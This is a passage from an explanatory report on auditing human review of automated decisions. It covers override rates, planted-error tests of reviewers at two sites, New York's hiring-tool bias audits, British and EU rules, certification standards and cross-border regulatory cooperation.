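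That is a strong argument against publishing the rate by itself, but not against disclosure. Companies could report both the number of requests and the number of times the advice was wrong, using common definitions. Commercial sensitivity is a reason to withhold recordings and software details from competitors, and perhaps to delay publication by a few months. It does not justify keeping the figures from a safety regulator, who can protect confidential information, and it does not outweigh the interest of people who share the road with these cars and never agreed to take part in their development. An annual total for each company would show them how much the cars depend on human help without revealing how the software works.

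## How human review can be audited across borders

If the self-driving companies published how often their remote assistants give wrong advice, or the delivery platform published a detection rate for its reviewers, the figures would come from the companies' own counts. Outsiders could rely on them only if someone independent had checked them. For the delivery platform, the checker would have to examine a score designed in the United States, reviewers in Manila and records in Ireland.

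An audit is an independent examination of an activity against a stated standard. An audit of human review examines whether reviewers have the authority, information and time to change a wrong output, and how often they do so. In a test of the model, by contrast, a tester runs the software on cases with known answers and counts its errors. Such a test could show that 5% of the platform's fraud flags are wrong, but it would not measure whether the ten reviewers correct those errors.

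### What the auditor needs

| Evidence | What an auditor can learn from it | How it can mislead | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case logs | What the reviewer opened and decided | A log may contain the click but not what was on the screen | Platform |
| Time per case | Whether the reviewer could have read the file | A file can stay open while the reviewer is at lunch | Contractor |
| Instructions | When reviewers may reject a flag or ask for more information | Supervisors may give different orders aloud | Platform and contractor |
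| Quotas and quality scores | What reviewers gain or lose by disagreeing with the model | Informal targets leave no document | Contractor |
| Interviews | Pressures and obstacles that no document mentions | Reviewers may fear for their jobs | Reviewers |
| Cases with known answers | How many wrong flags reviewers correct and how many correct flags they reject | Test cases may be easier than real ones | Auditor |

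Suppose the platform's written instructions allow reviewers to phone restaurants, but the logs show no calls in a month with 4,000 flags. In interviews, reviewers say the office phones cannot dial France. The platform could fix that quickly. An auditor who had read only the instructions would have reported that reviewers were free to investigate.

Interviews are much less useful for measuring accuracy, because people may not notice when a machine misleads them, as happened to the clinicians in the knee-scan experiment. An auditor should ask reviewers about their working conditions and use test cases to find what they miss.

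An auditor also has to know how cases reach the reviewer. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had one AI model sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups. Yorke then assumed that a person would check every output with a confidence score below 0.99. Accuracy varied little between set-ups, from 68.2% to 70.3%, but the share of outputs that would have gone to review ranged from 0.9% to 41%. The method of extracting the scores may explain part of this spread, because in some set-ups Yorke could have taken the score before the model reached its final answer. An auditor therefore needs to know the set-up as well as the threshold to tell how many cases reviewers will receive.

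Yorke's results also count against a shortcut for producing known answers: running a model several times and trusting it whenever the answers agree. On 191 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same label, but the human coders had chosen a different one. Keeping only the questions on which all eight agreed raised the main set-up's measured accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without improving any answers. An auditor who dropped disputed cases from a test of reviewers could inflate the reviewers' results in the same way.

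### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate is often the first figure an auditor gets, because any case system that stores the model's output and the reviewer's decision can produce it. If reviewers rejected 200 of 10,000 flags, the rate is 2%, but very different teams could have the same rate.

| | Perfect review, 98% of flags correct | Random rejection, 98% of flags correct | No mistaken rejections, 90% of flags correct |
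|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Wrong flags that reviewers reject | 200 | 4 | 200 |
| Correct flags that reviewers reject | 0 | 196 | 0 |
| Honest couriers who lose their accounts | 0 | 196 | 800 |
| Detection rate | 100% | 2% | 20% |

The last column shows the best possible result for a team with a 2% override rate reviewing the poorer model. If any of the team's 200 rejections were mistaken, it would have caught fewer than 200 of the 1,000 errors.

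In the symbols of the earlier formula for the error left after review, the override rate *o* is

*o* = *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*

The last term cannot be negative, so the detection rate *d* is at most *o*/*e*. If the override rate *o* is 2% and the model's error rate *e* is 10%, *d* is at most 20%. An auditor needs to know *e* to use this limit, and cannot work it out from the override rate alone.

To find out, an auditor could check a random sample of the flags that reviewers confirmed, say 400 of the 9,800, against restaurant records. If review was perfect, none of the 400 will be wrong. If 90% of the original flags were correct, about 33 will be wrong even in the best case. From those 33 errors, the auditor could estimate that reviewers wrongly closed between 540 and 1,070 accounts. Finding no errors would be good evidence that review was perfect, but not proof, since the 9,800 could still include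 about 70 wrongful closures.

The override rate is more useful as a warning sign. If it falls from 6% to 1% in the week after the contractor introduces a new quality score, an auditor has good reason to ask why.

### Comparing two sites with planted errors

An auditor can test reviewers by putting wrong flags with known answers into their normal queue and counting how many they reject. This avoids relying on old cases, for which restaurants may have deleted their records. Airports test their staff similarly, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. Reviewers should know that these tests take place but not which cases are tests, and a planted flag must never close a real courier's account.

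Suppose the platform also has reviewers in Lisbon, and an auditor plants 100 comparable errors at each site. Manila catches 30 and Lisbon catches 45, a difference of 15 percentage points. Chance affects both counts, so the auditor calculates a 95% interval, using a method that captures the true difference in about 95% of such tests:

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.45 × 0.55/100) = 0.15 ± 0.13

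The interval runs from about 2 to 28 points. Lisbon is probably better, but its advantage could be trivial or large enough to justify moving the work.

If the contractor allows only 20 planted cases per site and the detection rates stay the same, Manila catches six and Lisbon nine. The interval for the difference then runs from about −15 to +45 points, so the auditor cannot tell which site is better. A contractor that wanted to hide a difference could get this result by restricting access, then announce that the audit had found no significant difference. Auditors should therefore publish the interval and name whoever limited the sample.

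Even 100 cases may give less information than the formula assumes, because one careless reviewer can miss many of them. If ten reviewers at each site judge ten planted cases each, and results from the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large. The interval widens to about −3 to +33 points, making the evidence for Lisbon's advantage much weaker. Spreading each site's 100 cases across more reviewers would narrow the interval.

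Planting too many errors at once would also distort the result, since reviewers who notice that half their flags are wrong will start checking properly. The platform's 200 daily flags already include about ten wrong ones. Planting five more a day raises the share of wrong flags from 5% to about 7% and gives the auditor 100 planted cases in 20 working days.

The kinds of errors an auditor plants matter as much as the number. Some could be visible on the map and others only in the restaurant's records. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors visible on the map and none of the others, more training will achieve little, because the problem is what the screen shows them.

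### New York's audits and the human exception

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), the best-known audit law for automated decisions about people, does not cover the human reviewer. It applies to software that employers use to screen applicants or candidates for promotion, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), employers must complete a "bias audit" within a year before using such a tool and must notify candidates. The enforcement rule took effect on 5 July 2023.

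These audits test the software's results. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest share to get an impact ratio. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.9. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The calculation leaves out what recruiters do with the tool's selections, so an employer could publish an excellent ratio even if its recruiters rejected most of the women the tool selected.

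Missing data can also make the ratio unreliable. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 bias audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024 in *Auditing the Audits*. They concluded that many tools' ratios could fall below 0.8 once the analysis allowed for applicants whose sex or race was unknown. In the example, suppose another 100 women applied without stating their sex, and the tool selected 20 of them. Including them would lower the women's selection rate from 36% to 28%, and their ratio to 0.7.

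The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, DCWP's rules limit this to employers that do one of three things:

- rely on the tool's output alone
- give the output more weight than any other criterion
- use it to overrule a conclusion reached by a person or from other factors

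An employer can therefore avoid the law by saying that its recruiters use their own discretion. Proskauer, a law firm, read the rules proposed in 2022 to mean that a tool is probably not covered unless its output is the only factor or the most significant one. On that reading, nobody has to audit the tool if a recruiter gives its score and an interview equal weight. Employers judge for themselves how much weight their recruiters give the score and do not have to publish that judgement.

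*Null Compliance* (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and found that 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices. The other 373 employers without a published audit may have broken the law, used no covered tool, or decided that the law did not apply because their recruiters had enough discretion. Outsiders could not tell which, a situation the study calls "null compliance". Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided the tools altogether, although the city had not yet brought any enforcement action. The journalism professor Hilke Schellmann, quoted by SHRM, an association for human resources managers, therefore slightly overstates the law's weakness when she calls it "absolutely toothless".

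An auditor could test how much weight recruiters give a score by changing it. Suppose recruiters assess 200 old applications, each with a high or low score that the auditor has assigned at random. If they invite 60% of applicants with high scores to interview and 20% of those with low scores, a high score raises the invitation rate by 40 percentage points. If five more years of experience raises the rate by only ten points, the recruiters are giving the score more weight than experience, regardless of the employer's policy. The same test would help a European court decide whether a lender "draws strongly" on a credit score.

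### An audit of the auditors' supervisor

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's (DCWP) enforcement of the city's law on automated hiring tools "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that DCWP had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached DCWP.

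Neither test concerned AI outputs, but the methods would work well for an audit of human review. The Comptroller's staff examined the same cases again and compared the answers, then tested the hotline with calls whose correct destination they knew. According to the Comptroller, DCWP did not use the workbook it had written for such checks or consult the city's technology office, although it could have. An auditor who read only the written procedures would have had a false picture of how DCWP's staff worked.

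Inspectors who check only published audits also miss employers that publish none because they say people make their decisions. DCWP has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and tool demonstrations where appropriate. These could help inspectors judge how recruiters use a score, especially if inspectors also compare the scores with the recruiters' decisions.

DCWP has become more aggressive since Sam Levine took over as commissioner in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists its early cases, none of them under the hiring law. In one, food delivery platforms settled minimum pay claims for more than $5 million. One company also agreed to reinstate up to 10,000 workers whose accounts it had allegedly closed wrongly. DCWP said it used monthly reports to monitor compliance. Such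 reports would give an auditor regular evidence, though a platform could fill them with override rates unless the regulator required better evidence.

In October, Levine's plan for regulating AI emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. DCWP now has more staff, a new research and analytics division and subpoena power. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Conditions for enforcing the law are better than in 2024, but the exception for human discretion remains. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders research on how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

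New York City's supervision of its own AI has a similar weakness. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that state auditors criticised the city for relying on agencies to declare which tools they use. An agency may not think to declare a tool that it sees as merely assisting its staff.

### British employers and "decision support"

In its March 2026 report on recruitment, the ICO suspected that some British employers had misjudged their recruiters' role and were automating decisions without realising it. Many of these employers described their tools as decision support, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. The ICO concluded that they might need more safeguards than they had.

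The ICO's method was good for discovering that employers misunderstood their own systems. But it did not measure how often recruiters corrected wrong outputs, so it would not be enough for comparing two employers or showing that one had improved.

The finding also casts doubt on surveys that rely on companies' own descriptions. The ICO's draft impact assessment cites research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. The recruitment report's finding is compatible with this, because the survey covered more than recruitment and a person can check an output without influencing the decision. But the assessment also infers that few British businesses use fully automated decisions, partly because many systems classed as "decision support" keep some human involvement. The recruitment report gives good reason not to accept that label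 without checking it.

The ICO wants employers to tell candidates when they use automation, how accurate it is and how to challenge the result. It also wants better monitoring for bias. It praised the practice of showing hiring managers only the relevant information about a candidate. An auditor would still have to check what is left out, because showing a recruiter only a score would remove irrelevant information but also leave almost nothing to review.

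### Obstacles at the border

The standard for an audit can depend on where the courier lives. Suppose an auditor finds that the Manila reviewers read every file and could reject any flag, but saw only the score and the map. That arguably satisfies the British draft guidance but not the EU guidelines, so two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same work.

Jurisdictions also differ on who should do the checking. Yorke analysed 37 British and EU documents on AI in public services and found that the British ones emphasise that public bodies should check their own use of AI, while the EU ones give developers substantial testing duties. If a British council and a German benefits office buy the same system, an auditor may have to look for the evidence in different organisations. Evidence from the developer will mostly concern the model, because developers rarely know how each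 office's reviewers work.

If an auditor in New York reads couriers' files stored in Dublin, the platform may be transferring personal data to the United States, just as it transfers data to the Philippines when a contractor in Manila reads them. This can create a legal problem, but the auditor can avoid much of it by working in Dublin or using files without names. The contractor may also object that time records are its reviewers' personal data. Replacing names with staff numbers would protect the reviewers, so the objection is a poor reason to provide 20 cases instead of 100.

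Language affects both the reviewers' work and the auditor's test of it. A Paris courier may have explained a delay in a French message that a reviewer in Manila read in machine translation. An auditor who does not read French cannot tell whether the reviewer ignored the explanation or received an unintelligible translation. When two sites work in different languages, the planted cases must be equally clear in both, or the auditor will measure translation quality. For interviews, the auditor needs an interpreter whom the contractor did not choose.

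An Irish regulator has no general power to enter an office in Manila. Even an auditor invited by the contractor may see unusually careful work, because managers know the date in advance. The auditor can check for this by comparing logs from the visit with those from ordinary weeks. If reviewers normally spend ten seconds per case but spent four minutes during the visit, the auditor should rely on the ordinary weeks. Reviewers who work from home are even harder to observe, and inspecting their homes would be too intrusive when auditors can get most of the evidence from logs and planted cases.

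Auditors' independence is difficult to secure because the company that needs a favourable result often pays for the audit. New York's rules exclude auditors who helped develop or use the tool, work for the employer or the supplier, or have a financial interest in either. But the employer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year. The Manila contractor's quality staff would be even less suitable, since they may have set the targets that cause the errors. A regulator could choose auditors from an approved list and charge the company for their work. That would reduce the pressure to please the client, but even an independent auditor would be of little use if the platform selected every file for review.

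### What a certificate can prove

International standards are attractive because companies in Dublin and Manila can follow the same text. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for managing AI in an organisation, including policies, assigned roles, risk assessments and internal audits. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the firms that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, including their auditors' competence. It partly addresses the problem of auditors who are unqualified or have conflicts of interest. Neither standard sets a minimum detection rate for human reviewers.

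Suppose the platform's objective is for a person to review every fraud flag. A certifier finds 10,000 human decisions for 10,000 flags, with good records and trained managers. The platform might earn its certificate even if reviewers caught only 20% of the errors. The same certificate would be far more informative if the objective were instead to catch at least 60% of planted errors at every site. A buyer therefore needs to read the objectives and check whether the certificate covers the contractor's office or only the platform's headquarters.

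The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been preparing more specific standards for the AI Act, including work on human oversight. Once the European Commission accepts such a standard and publishes its reference, authorities presume that a developer who follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements. Such a standard could improve review screens considerably by giving developers a common specification for what the screens must let people understand and do.

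However, the Act lets developers assess their own systems for most high-risk uses, including employment. Developers can test a review screen before selling it, but they cannot certify how a customer's reviewers will work under a quota introduced two years later. Auditors therefore have to examine human review where people use the system, and repeat the audit after any major change to the model, the screen or the workload.

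### Contracts that let an auditor in

The platform already has some rights to inspect its contractor. The GDPR requires a company's contract with a processor to allow audits, including inspections by the company or an auditor it appoints. Under the standard clauses for data transfers, the contractor also agrees to answer the European regulator's enquiries and submit to its audits concerning those clauses. The Irish regulator can rely on this agreement where it has no power of its own to enter a Philippine office.

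These rights concern data protection, so a contractor might refuse tests of how accurately its staff judge fraud. A better contract would explicitly allow those tests, including planted cases, as well as unannounced visits. It would require the contractor to keep time records and old instructions for several years, and protect reviewers who talk to an auditor without their managers present. It would also set a minimum number of test cases, large enough to give a useful confidence interval. To measure a difference like the one between Manila and Lisbon to within five points, an auditor would need about 700 planted errors at each site.

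A small platform could not manage that many every month. It could regularly run a smaller test to detect serious failures, such as a site where reviewers catch nothing, and save the large test for when it is deciding where to place the work.

The platform may prefer not to use its audit clauses, because a bad result would cost money to fix and could help couriers who sue. Regulators can reduce this problem by making access part of a settlement. Berkshire Associates' *Department of Justice Obtains Settlement Based on AI-Generated Job Advertisements* reports that the US Department of Justice obtained three years of monitoring, during which it can demand reports, inspect the company's premises and interview staff. An auditor of human review needs many of the same powers, but the government obtained them only after it had found a problem.

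### Joint investigations and shared results

When reviewers serve several countries, regulators can investigate together. In June 2024, the British and Canadian privacy regulators opened a joint investigation into a data breach at 23andMe, an American genetic testing company, and they announced their findings a year later. The British regulator fined the company £2.31 million, but the Canadian regulator had no power to impose a fine. The case concerned security, but the arrangement would suit human review because regulators can gather facts together and still apply their own laws.

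The GDPR's one-stop shop gives one EU regulator the lead in a cross-border case, and the regulation also allows joint operations, in which staff from several authorities work together. A French official could read the couriers' messages while an Irish one obtained the platform's staffing records. Neither could use a joint operation to compel the Manila contractor, so they would still need its contract or the help of Philippine authorities.

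Mutual recognition would go further, with one country accepting an audit done under another's rules. Without it, three regulators might test the same ten reviewers separately, at three times the cost and with more disruption to the reviewers' work. But companies could then choose to be audited in the country with the least demanding auditors.

Countries could limit that danger by recognising each other's measurements and leaving the legal conclusions to each regulator. A British authority could accept an Irish finding that reviewers caught 30 of 100 planted errors and had no access to restaurant records, then decide for itself whether their involvement was meaningful. For this to work, the audit would have to include the test cases, the sampling method, the workload on the days tested and any access the company refused. Regulators would probably agree on these technical requirements more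 easily than on a single definition of human involvement.

### Recruitment audits in 2027

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) announced on 11 November 2026 that its next coordinated action will concern automated decisions in recruitment, including those made with AI. National regulators will examine how employers using candidate screening tools respect the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access. Participation is voluntary, and the action will start in 2027.

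The EDPB's *Coordinated Enforcement Framework* describes coordinated actions as work on one topic with an agreed method. Earlier actions dealt with people's rights to see their data and to have it erased. Recruitment will be a harder subject. A regulator can check from documents whether a company answered an access request, but needs evidence beyond the documents to learn whether a recruiter exercised judgement. The EDPB also has a pool of outside experts, who could help authorities that lack staff with the right technical skills.

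The action's results will depend largely on the method regulators choose. A questionnaire that asks whether a person reviews each rejection will mostly collect the kind of answers that misled British employers about their own tools. Regulators could instead ask for time records and instructions, interview recruiters and test a smaller number of employers with planted applications. Candidates who have requested their data under the right of access may also have evidence that the employer did not offer.

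Coordination would make such tests more precise. If one authority plants 70 errors and recruiters catch 40% of them, the 95% confidence interval is about 11 percentage points either way. If ten authorities use comparable cases and together plant 700 errors, the interval for the average catch rate shrinks to under four points, before allowing for differences between employers. The average could hide employers whose recruiters catch no errors, so each authority would still have to examine its own results. The British regulator is outside the EDPB but could use the same test applications, which would allow the first direct comparison of human review under British and EU rules.
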